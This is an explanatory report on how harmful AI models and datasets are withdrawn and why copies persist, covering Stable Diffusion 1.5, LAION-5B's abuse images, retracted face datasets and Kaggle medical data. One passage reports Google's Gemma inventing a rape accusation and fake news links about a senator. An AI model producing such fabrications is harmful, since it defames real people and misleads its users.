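Copies of Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 replaced the original almost at once. Longpre and colleagues list the most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One called stable-diffusion-v1-5 had 2.4% of the downloads, compared with 2.8% for the leader, DeepSeek-R1. Another, with "archive" added to the name, had 1.1%. Both were presumably re-uploads, since Runway's original dates from 2022.

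These percentages may overstate how many people were using the model. Some software downloads old models automatically, and Longpre and colleagues try to exclude such downloads by counting only those within a year of a model's creation. But a re-upload has a new creation date, so this filter can include its downloads even if they come from old programs redirected to the new address.

Stable Diffusion v1.5 was still easy to find long afterwards. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* page hosted a version that Apple had converted for its own devices, and DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page offered the model as a hosted service. An archival copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in July 2026, and a mirror, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online that August. The mirror's uploader disclaims any connection with Runway.

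### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. In 2025, people could download it, use it through Google's API or try it in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. After Marsha Blackburn, a US senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had defamed her, Google removed it from AI Studio but kept it available for download and through the API.

Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about false child abuse allegations that Gemma had produced against her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She then found that Gemma, when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, invented an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign and supplied links to supposed news reports. In a letter to Google's chief executive,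 Sundar Pichai, she wrote that there had never been such an accusation or such a person. Her campaign had been in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated articles. She called the answer defamation and rejected the idea that it was a harmless "hallucination", the usual word for false statements that a model presents as fact.

By 3 November Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that Google's public statement did not directly address her letter. Google said that non-developers had been using Gemma in AI Studio to ask factual questions, and that it had never intended the model for consumers to use this way. Developers kept their access through the API, and the weights stayed available.

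Google also replied to Blackburn privately. According to her open letter of 19 November (Blackburn, 2025), Google described hallucinations as unavoidable in all language models, distinguished "consumer products" from "developer models", and considered the removal of Gemma from AI Studio a sufficient remedy. She objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, which could go on producing the same falsehoods. She put the number of Gemma's downloaders at more than 200 million. Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the fault. She wanted Google to shut its models down until it could control them.

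Blackburn was right that the removal left the fault in place, since it didn't change the weights. It probably did reduce how many people would see a false answer, because a chat website is the easiest way to ask a model a question. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker. Gemini is a hosted product, and Google may have prevented the false answer with a filter or a web search, which developers running Gemma don't have to use. Google could carry out the shutdown she demanded on AI Studio and the API, but it could not shut down the downloaded copies.

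### Measures that can still reach copies

The table sets out the remaining measures and who has to cooperate for each to work.

| Measure | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can achieve | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | The sharing site | Makes public copies harder to find | Other sites and private copies |
| Gating, set up before release | People who download the model | Gives the developer a list of recipients | Anyone who gets a reposted copy |
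| Licence terms | Each holder, unless a court intervenes | Create a duty to update, or to stop use after a breach | Holders who don't know or don't care |
| Corrected successor | Each holder | Removes the fault for those who switch | Everyone who keeps the old version |
| Warning on the model page | Each holder | Informs those who read it | Users of mirrors and derivatives |
| Removal by a hosting service | The service | Ends access for all its customers | Rival services and private copies |

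Researchers have studied *takedown* more than any other measure. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image generators that openly advertise a purpose the sites prohibit or restrict, such as making sexual images, and found nearly 24,000, counting versions and copies separately. The sites themselves had copied about two in five of these from other sites. One archive still gave access to nearly a thousand models that the image-model site Civitai had banned.

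*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of people on 4chan who make fake nude images, found something similar. Of the models they shared through an archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once. Both studies show that a ban often fails to make a model unavailable, but neither can be used to estimate a failure rate, because both started from models that had survived. They also don't count people who gave up looking after a takedown.

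Sites also enforce their rules at different speeds. When Civitai banned deepfake models of real people in 2025, users organised to save over 5,000 of them and re-upload them to Hugging Face. The re-uploads also broke Hugging Face's rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

Takedowns could work better than this. The Hugging Face copies that Wang and colleagues traced from the archive came from only 424 accounts, so action against a few hundred uploaders could remove many models. Most of the repositories had no useful description, which makes them hard to find through user reports. Sites could instead inspect the files. The method in *modelDNA* reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with seven billion weights, a small part of the whole, and compares this "fingerprint" with those of other models. It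 can also estimate the proportions in which someone merged several models. This would help sites find renamed or altered copies.

*Gating* means users must accept conditions, and sometimes give their details, before they can download a model. Meta gates its Llama models. The developer then has a list of people to warn, much as UK Biobank knew which researchers held its data. But the developer must set up the gate before release, and if one recipient reposts the files without a gate, others can download them without accepting the conditions or giving their details.

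A licence can impose duties on people who already have the weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, according to Runway's original Hugging Face page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*. It requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, and the licensor reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks the licence. In practice, the licensor has no remote connection to a file on someone's own computer, and the duty to update is of little use when the developer removes a model without offering a replacement.

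Meta's licence for Llama comes closer to a recall. If a user breaches the terms, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. But a fault in the model is not a breach by the user. If Meta discovered that a version of Llama was dangerous, it could use this clause only against users who had broken the terms, and they are perhaps the least likely to comply.

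Licence terms also get lost as models move from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models, often from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed popular models into about 140,000 software projects on GitHub. When a model had an AI-specific licence that limited its use, the project kept that type of licence in only 0.4% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a later audit, puts the figure at 4.2%. A new label does not cancel the original terms, but someone who sees only the label won't know that those terms exist.

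A *corrected successor* and a *warning* are the gentlest measures, and they can reach people who want to do the right thing. The continued downloads of re-uploaded copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that a better model is not enough to make everyone switch. People kept downloading them even though the uploader of the archival copy describes the model as several major generations out of date. Some had a practical reason to keep using version 1.5, because adapters made for it need that version to work.

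Warnings on a model's original page often don't reach the pages of its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card, the document that describes a model and its limitations, is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. A developer who adds a warning to the original card cannot add it to the derivatives' cards.

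*Hosting services* are a more promising target, because many people who use open-weight models never download them. A service that runs such a model for its customers can end their access with one decision, as Google did when it removed Gemma from AI Studio. Other companies may decide differently, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2. Wang and colleagues found two services offering access to 3,930 of the prohibited image models, so persuading two companies could cut off many models for people who lack the equipment to run them themselves.

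A developer has to notice misuse before it can target any of these measures. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests checking publicly posted derivatives and watching for abuse of similar hosted models, on the assumption that people misuse downloaded models in the same ways. Developers still cannot see how people use downloaded models privately.

### A reason for caution, and a protection

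Because these measures are so unreliable, several researchers want developers to do more of the safety work before release. Casper and colleagues recommend *staged deployment*, in which a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses and only then decides whether to publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and on the risks of the particular setting. WizardLM-2 supports their case, because a procedural mistake became permanent within a few hours of release. Microsoft could have withdrawn the model if it had first run a trial on a hosted service.

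The same permanence protects people who depend on a model. Developers withdraw hosted models for many reasons, which can harm research. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that used fifteen models through an outside provider between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of them were no longer available, so nobody could rerun those measurements through the same service, although the researchers had kept the original answers.

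With open weights and enough computing power, researchers can keep using exactly the version they tested. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) considers this a major advantage, though it warns that an open-weight model can also become unavailable. Researchers can then use the model only if someone has kept a copy. The unofficial mirrors of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which frustrated calls to withdraw the model, would also let a researcher check an old result or study the model's faults.

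*Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organisation, such as a business or public body, can go on using and fine-tuning its copy of a model even if the developer stops releasing new versions or adopts stricter terms. But it can't rebuild the model from a different mixture of data unless the developer has also published the data and the training recipe. Without these, it may be unable to properly repair a fault inherited from the original training data.

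The strength of each argument depends on the fault. Poor answers or an irritating manner mostly affect the model's users, who can decide for themselves whether to keep it. If a model helps people make weapons or abusive images, the victims are other people, who had no say in the download. The case for holding back weights until after a trial is much stronger for models with those abilities.

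## How are harmful datasets withdrawn, and why do copies stay in use?

Datasets spread as easily as model weights, and the people they harm often had no say in that either. Many of these people appear in the data because somebody took their photographs from the web or filmed them in public. Since 2019, the creators of several well-known image datasets have withdrawn them over such faults. Researchers have kept using some of them for years, mostly through derivatives with different names.

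### Four early cases

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compares how the creators of six datasets removed all or part of them. The four best-known cases follow.

| Dataset | Fault | What its creators removed | Explanation they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million face photographs collected by Microsoft | No consent; many of the "celebrities" were private individuals | Everything, in April 2019 | Microsoft told a newspaper that "the research challenge is over" |
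| DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus | Filming outdoors and open publication, both against the university's ethics rules | Everything, in April 2019 | An apology in the student newspaper, but nothing on the dataset's website |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Slurs and other offensive labels; no consent | Everything, in 2020 | A public letter asking people to stop using the data and delete their copies |
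| ImageNet | Offensive labels on photographs of people | Over 600,000 images, in 2019 | An audit that found 1,593 of 2,832 categories of people "potentially offensive" |

The labels in ImageNet and Tiny Images came from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s. ImageNet's team could check its categories one by one, remove the offensive ones and keep the rest of the dataset. The creators of Tiny Images decided they could not do the same, because the pictures were too small for anyone to find all the offensive ones.

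*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) suggests another remedy, which is to replace such pictures with photographs of people who have agreed to take part and been paid. It also warns that only wealthy institutions might be able to afford these datasets, and that most of the people in them might be poor.

Researchers often call the withdrawals of Tiny Images, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC "retractions", but only the creators of Tiny Images told people not to use the data. The MS-Celeb-1M website showed filler text after April 2019, and the DukeMTMC site was unreachable. Visitors to either site could not tell whether the data was harmful or the server had been switched off.

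### How much use followed

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) measured the use of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after they were withdrawn. They listed the derivatives of both datasets, including models trained on them, and collected papers that cited either dataset or one of its better-known derivatives. Because a paper can cite a dataset without using it, one of the researchers read a fifth of these papers and noted which data each had used. The sample totaled 946 papers, including some on a third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild.

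DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were both withdrawn in 2019. In the fifth of the paper collection that was examined, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. Scaling these counts up to the whole collection gives roughly 365 and 270 uses.

Very little of this use involved the original files. All but one of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC were of derived datasets, mainly DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pedestrian images cropped from the original video. Researchers use it to test whether software can recognise the same person on different cameras. Of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M, 11 were of the original, 17 of derived datasets and 26 of models trained on it.

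The original MS-Celeb-1M was also easy to find. According to Luccioni and colleagues, somebody uploaded it to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Microsoft's licence prohibited distributing the dataset or its derivatives, but the licence disappeared with the website, and Peng and colleagues could find it only in a web archive. Of 21 software repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three kept the dataset's restriction to non-commercial use.

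These counts may overstate new use of the data after April 2019, because some of the 2020 papers must have been under way or in review before then. They also miss some use, because Peng and colleagues couldn't find every derivative and did not measure use outside published research. The study doesn't show how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed online, so the withdrawals may have prevented some use.

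Later evidence is less complete. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, and found code for cleaning the data but no machine learning system that used the data. A search by name can easily miss derivatives, which have names such as MS1MV2 and MS1MV3.

Researchers made MS1MV3 by removing mislabelled and poor-quality pictures from MS-Celeb-1M, leaving pictures of about 93,000 people. *MSConv* (2025) describes it as widely used in recent years, and *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) trained face recognition models on it. In October 2026, seven and a half years after Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) was still improving MS1MV3 by correcting duplicates, badly cropped faces and cases where one person appeared as two. This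 cleaning makes the data more useful but does not address the lack of consent.

Some researchers knowingly use datasets with consent problems. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a study of methods for disguising faces, used MS1MV2 and acknowledged that the people in it had not given individual consent. It also used MegaFace, whose creators stopped distributing it around the time of a New York Times investigation into its use of Flickr photographs.

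These papers are only examples, so they can't show whether use of withdrawn datasets is rising or falling. Removing every copy of MS-Celeb-1M might not help the people in it much, because their faces may also be in other datasets. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) compared MS1MV3, which is derived from MS-Celeb-1M, with WebFace42M, a separate collection of 42 million face images. It flagged about 82,800 of the roughly 93,400 identities in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M.

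Withdrawals also appear to persuade some researchers not to use a dataset. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022) avoided DukeMTMC-ReID because it had been withdrawn, and avoided another dataset that had disappeared from its website for unknown reasons. *Instruct-ReID* (2023) checked that none of the datasets it used for person re-identification had been withdrawn.

Researchers who would rather stop using a withdrawn dataset still have to show that a new method beats older ones, and the published results for the older methods may be based on that dataset. Kellenberger's *About Datasets* advises conference authors to generally avoid withdrawn datasets and to justify any exception in detail, for example when no other fair comparison is possible. Reviewers are not allowed to demand a comparison on withdrawn data.

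### How researchers found abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B presented a different problem because it contained links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The links came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the captions were the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who can't see them. LAION used a model to discard captions that did not match their images, and scored each image for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable. Anyone who wanted to train a model on LAION-5B had to download the images from the original websites.

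In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). But nobody had measured the problem, partly because people can't legally search for such images.

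Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, got around this with *hash matching*. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file to serve as its fingerprint. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can check a picture against the lists without looking at it.

There are two main types of hash. A *cryptographic hash* identifies an exact file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. A *perceptual hash*, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is based on what the image looks like, so it can still match after the image is resized or compressed. Neither can identify an abuse image that is not yet on a list.

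Thiel explained the search to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. His team sent image links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images and by default accepted about five requests a second. Checking all of LAION-5B at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so the team began with the links that LAION's own scores marked as most likely to be unsuitable.

When PhotoDNA reported a match, the team sent the link to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images and could rule out mistakes. The team then searched the dataset for images with similar content to the confirmed ones and found hundreds of thousands more to check with PhotoDNA. To look for abuse images that were not on any list, the team used a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre.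 It also compared cryptographic hashes in LAION's files with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The search found more than 3,000 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, although they may have worked when developers downloaded the images to train their models. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the dataset contained two to five times as many abuse images as the team had found.

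### The takedown and the cleaned version

On 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking down its datasets. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse material. It also urged people who had LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links.

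LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known about them for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the maintainer of faulty software before they tell the public, and LAION thought Stanford should have done the same. An earlier warning would have let LAION stop new downloads sooner, but it would not have reached people who already had the dataset. News coverage was probably the most effective way to notify them.

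Thiel had expected to fix the dataset by deleting a few thousand links. But the sites that store datasets keep a record of every change, so anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to child abuse images.

LAION removed the harmful links along with tens of millions of others. It obtained about 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and another 3,114 from Thiel. In early 2023 it had already calculated hashes for every image in LAION-5B, to protect users from people who might replace the pictures behind the links, so it could compare the two sets of hashes without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report.

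LAION then deleted about 65 million entries that had both a very high score for unsuitable content and suspicious words in their captions. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out about 176 million entries, including most adult sexual content. LAION released both versions in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children.

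LAION describes 2,236 links as an upper limit because many of them were probably dead. That limit is reasonable for the images on its partners' lists, but LAION-5B may have contained other abuse images. LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which miss altered copies, and the lists only went up to July 2024. The mass deletion may have removed some of the images that the hashes missed.

### What the new version can do for old copies

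People who still have LAION-5B can clean it by deleting every entry that is missing from the newer Re-LAION-5B, along with any pictures they downloaded from the links in those entries. The same method works on derivatives of LAION-5B. Users lose a small share of harmless data and don't learn which of the deleted links led to images of abuse.

This comes closer to a recall than anything Microsoft or Duke attempted, but it depends entirely on the people who hold copies. LAION can't force them to make the comparison, and it can't check whether they have. People must give their affiliation to download Re-LAION-5B from Hugging Face, so LAION will at least know whom to contact about a future fault.

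People who hold copies have a legal reason to act. Thiel's report, quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, concluded that anyone who had downloaded the images, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal ones. But Thiel told Hendrix that nobody was sure how the law applied to a thousand such images among billions, because legislators had in mind people who collect them on purpose.

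A dataset made of links to images can lose its harmful contents even after it has been copied, unlike one that contains the images themselves. If the original website deletes an image, the link stops working in every copy of the dataset, including copies that nobody knows about. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the team sent the links to child protection organisations and that removal of the images had begun. Future users of the dataset can't download the deleted images, but people who have already downloaded them still have them.

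Dataset creators can also use their reliance on the original websites as an excuse for not removing data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that this was up to the website that hosted the images. The paper finds the same weakness in DataComp CommonPool, another huge list of image links, which its creators intended as a successor to LAION-5B. People have to discover for themselves that they are in it before they can ask to be removed.

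None of this changes the models that developers had already trained on LAION-5B, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel thought most of the harm came from those models, not the dataset.

NudeNet is a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the set contained nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse or other harmful material involving minors. NudeNet had been on Academic Torrents since June 2019, and the images were no longer available there after the centre sent a removal notice. The centre also examined 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet and found that, as with MS-Celeb-1M, more had used a model trained on the dataset (29) than the dataset itself (13).

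### A standard procedure for withdrawal

Luccioni and colleagues thought that researchers often used withdrawn datasets because they did not know about the withdrawal or the reasons for it. They proposed that dataset creators publish a standard report, and illustrated the report with FaceFeels, an imaginary dataset of six million faces for training software to recognise emotions.

| Part of the report | What it sets out | The FaceFeels example |
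|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why the data is going, and whom it could harm | No consent from the people pictured; doubts that faces reveal emotions reliably |
| Execution and mitigation | How access will end, and which derivatives are affected | The lab emails everyone who applied for the data and asks another site to remove its copy |
| Appeal | How people can challenge the decision | Users have 30 days to object, and the lab answers within 15 |
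| Timeline | How long users have to adapt | The lab removes the data 30 days after the announcement |
| Later access | Who may still see the data, and for what purpose | Researchers doing audits or fairness studies, but nobody training a model |
| Publication check | What authors must tell conferences | Authors with approved access submit the access rules with their paper |

A month's notice would be too long for child abuse images, and the framework lets creators act faster when the data is causing harm. In the example, users can appeal if they want to keep the data or need more time. The example assumes that the lab has its users' email addresses, which many publishers of free downloads don't have.

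One of the framework's two other parts is a permanent identifier for each dataset, such as the DOI (digital object identifier) that journals give their articles. A DOI leads to a record that the dataset's creators can update, so the withdrawal report can replace the data at the same address. Luccioni and colleagues cite research in which only about 3% of computer vision datasets had DOIs.

The other part is a central list of withdrawn datasets, run by a major conference or professional body. It would record when a dataset is illegal in one country but allowed in another, and people other than the creators could use it to report faults.

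### Who has adopted it

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has come closest, with a code of ethics announced in April 2023 that covers two of the proposals (NeurIPS, 2023). It instructs authors to check that a dataset is still available for use, and not to use one its creators have taken down except to audit or criticise it. The conference can reject papers that break the code. It also refers authors to its own list of withdrawn datasets, though only as "some indication" of which ones are known.

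The rule depends on reviewers recognising datasets derived from withdrawn ones. That should be easy for DukeMTMC-ReID, which includes the name of its source, DukeMTMC, but it is harder to tell from the name MS1MV3 that the dataset comes from MS-Celeb-1M. Papers often don't help reviewers trace the data, either. Peng and colleagues checked 60 papers and found that only six said where to get the data they had used.

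By 2025, NeurIPS also had rules on where to store new datasets. Its *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* refers to these rules and to Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. The rules and the format should make datasets easier to trace, but neither requires a plan for withdrawing them.

In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues found no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. On Hugging Face, much still depends on the uploader. For example, LAION chose to ask users for their affiliations, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection of posts by AI agents, promises to acknowledge removal requests within 24 hours and act on them within 30 days.

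Even if Hugging Face and Kaggle, another popular site for sharing data, adopted the whole framework, many datasets would still be stored elsewhere. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 papers that introduced datasets between 2021 and 2023. Twenty used Hugging Face and eight used Kaggle, while 44 used a personal or laboratory website. If the owner abandons such a website, any withdrawal notice on it is likely to disappear.

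*Deprecating Benchmarks* proposes withdrawal reports and public lists for benchmarks. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises researchers to prepare for problems such as withdrawn datasets.

### Deleting data without destroying the evidence

Withdrawing a dataset can make it harder to investigate the models built on it. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whose criticism led to the changes in ImageNet, also worried about datasets disappearing, arguing that researchers need to be able to study the data used to train systems that affect people's lives. Thiel, for example, could search LAION-5B only because it was public. He suspected that other image generators had similar problems, but their developers had not released the training data.

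Luccioni and colleagues propose keeping one copy of a withdrawn dataset under restricted access, as in the FaceFeels example. This lets auditors examine the data while keeping it away from people who want to train models. But the people in the pictures have to accept that the lab still has their images, and somebody has to pay for storage and decide who gets access.

Other researchers don't publish the pictures or posts themselves. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) covers more than 930,000 TikTok posts about two German elections, over 330,000 of which later disappeared from the platform. The public release contains only the posts' identification numbers and a program for fetching whatever is still online. Academics can request the deleted posts, which are useful for studying what disappears from political debate. But users had deleted about two thirds of these posts themselves, and they may not want researchers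 to have them.

*SURGE* (2026) is a dataset for studying public feeling on social media. With each new version, its maintainers drop posts that are no longer public and record how many removal requests they have applied. But anyone who wants to reproduce an earlier result needs the version the original researchers used, which may still include the deleted posts. The maintainers therefore can't both fully honour deletions and keep every old result reproducible.

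A laboratory can't simply keep a copy of child abuse images for future auditors, because possessing them may be a crime. Authorised organisations can keep the images as evidence, while everyone else uses hashes, which are codes computed from the images, to check whether another dataset contains them. But researchers can't use hashes to retrain a model on the original data and measure how much the images influenced it.

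## How are errors in published data and benchmarks corrected?

A dataset can also fail because its contents are wrong or because nobody can find out where they came from. If the original records still exist, the publisher can check the wrong values against them and make corrections. If the source is unknown, the publisher has nothing to check against, and the main options are to warn people or withdraw the data.

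### Two medical datasets of unknown origin

Google's data-sharing site Kaggle hosts over 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Users upload the datasets and earn rankings and badges for popular ones. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was looking for health data on Kaggle when he noticed that some widely used datasets included no information about where their patients came from.

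Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two of these datasets, one on stroke risk in more than 5,000 people and the other on diabetes risk in 100,000 people. ERR's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian account of reporting by Nature, says that the uploader of the stroke data called its source confidential. The uploader of the diabetes data refused to name a source, citing privacy.

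The researchers scored both datasets on nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting on models that predict a patient's illness. These items cover *provenance*, meaning when, where, why and how the data was collected. Both datasets scored zero out of nine (QUT, 2026).

The numbers were suspicious too. The datasets contained thousands of duplicated patients, and the 100,000 people in the diabetes data had only 18 different blood glucose values. Very few values were missing, although real patients skip appointments and drop out of studies. Gibson and colleagues conclude only that nobody can verify the data, and none of this proves that somebody invented it. That is still reason enough not to use models trained on the data on patients, because if the data were invented, the models would have learned whatever patterns the inventor put in.

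Researchers in 32 countries had nevertheless used the two datasets to build prediction models in 125 peer-reviewed studies. About two thirds of the stroke papers and four fifths of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice. One model appeared in a medical device patent, and 86 review articles cited the models.

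Evidence of clinical use is limited. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes one paper that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors were introducing their model at a local heart clinic. These are the authors' accounts, and they don't show how many patients were affected or whether anyone was harmed. Another 11 models became computer or phone tools, and two of them, both stroke calculators, were still online in July 2026, according to The Medical Republic.

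The reviews may spread the fault furthest. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT and one of the study's authors, told Retraction Watch that they have a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. Some papers also credited the stroke data to reputable sources, but they variously named clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization and McKinsey's health records, which can't all be right.

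### Retractions without a withdrawal

Gibson and Barnett wanted journals to mark every study built on the two datasets with an *expression of concern*, a notice that warns readers of serious doubts about a paper. By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the studies, or about 6%. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI, which together had published 31 of the studies, said in the spring that they were investigating or would do so.

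*Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, retracted three papers because their authors could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy. The journal did not have to prove that the data was false, which is a sensible rule for data of unknown origin because such proof may never exist.

One of the authors, Naeem Ramzan, had defended the choice of dataset by citing 25 other articles that used it. In July, a new preprint went further, calling the stroke dataset "widely adopted" and saying that more than 100 articles had used it. That figure came from Barnett's work warning people about the dataset. The engineer M. Karpagam gave a better defence. According to ERR, she told Nature that developers often use public data to try out an algorithm and that her team had not intended to draw clinical conclusions. But most of the 125 papers did make recommendations for practice.

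Kaggle declined to remove either dataset because neither broke its terms of service. It allows synthetic data, which it considers suitable for developing and comparing models but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. It relies on uploaders to describe what they post, which fails when an uploader implies that synthetic patients are real. When Gibson complained, a Kaggle representative replied that it was unclear what response he was looking for.

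### The complaint that worked

Barnett had more success with a third dataset, "Facial droop and facial paralysis image", though not by criticising its science. The dataset supposedly contained 1,024 pictures of different stroke patients, but it included duplicates, pictures of Sylvester Stallone as Rambo and several other film stars, and many pictures of people with Bell's palsy, a different condition that also makes one side of the face droop. A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the dataset to train a model to detect strokes in real time.

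Barnett told Kaggle that the dataset was nonsense, but Kaggle left it up. He then traced four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* with a reverse image search. Several appeared to show a girl who had agreed to let the paper's authors use her pictures. Barnett alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about copyright, and Kaggle had taken the dataset down by July 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

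The page now shows only an error message. Kaggle says it gives the uploader its reasons and explains how to appeal. It did not answer a question about how it informs the dataset's users, who have models to fix. *Scientific Reports* retracted the December paper on 29 June and removed its text to protect the people pictured, but at least two other papers published in 2026 had used the same images.

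The tabular stroke dataset was still online when Retraction Watch reported the removal, and researchers were still training models on it. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out how common such problems are. The cases so far don't show this, because the researchers picked datasets that already looked suspicious.

Another case emerged in November 2026. More than a dozen papers published since 2023 claimed that AI could tell a person's blood type from a fingerprint. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reported that the papers' images apparently came from the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which contains 6,000 prints from 600 people and no blood types. Someone seems to have added blood types to versions uploaded to Kaggle. The original dataset needs no correction, and retracting it would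 penalize its publisher for labels it did not include.

Phelan (2026) reports in *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data* that one of those Kaggle versions now leads to an error page. One paper's lead author said his team had used the data in good faith. Elsevier and the engineering body IEEE, which published some of the papers, are investigating.

### The autism photographs

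A dataset of children's faces was unreliable and collected without proper consent. In 2019, Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs from websites about autism, added pictures of other children and uploaded the collection to Kaggle. It contained more than 2,900 images, half of them labelled autistic. He had not identified the children, so nobody could check the diagnoses. The two groups of pictures also came from different kinds of websites, so a model could score well by learning differences between the photographs that had nothing to do with autism.

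Kaggle removed the dataset in 2022 for breaking its terms. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive, and two other users posted apparent copies on Kaggle itself. These copies disappeared only after journalists asked Google about them, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the data.

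Springer Nature began its retractions in November 2025, more than three years after Kaggle removed the dataset. It had come across the dataset while investigating two papers. It then searched everything it had published, planned 38 retractions and contacted other publishers. Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford who had criticised the dataset, called this "amazingly proactive". By searching for a faulty dataset, a publisher can find dozens of papers at once instead of dealing with them one by one as complaints arrive.

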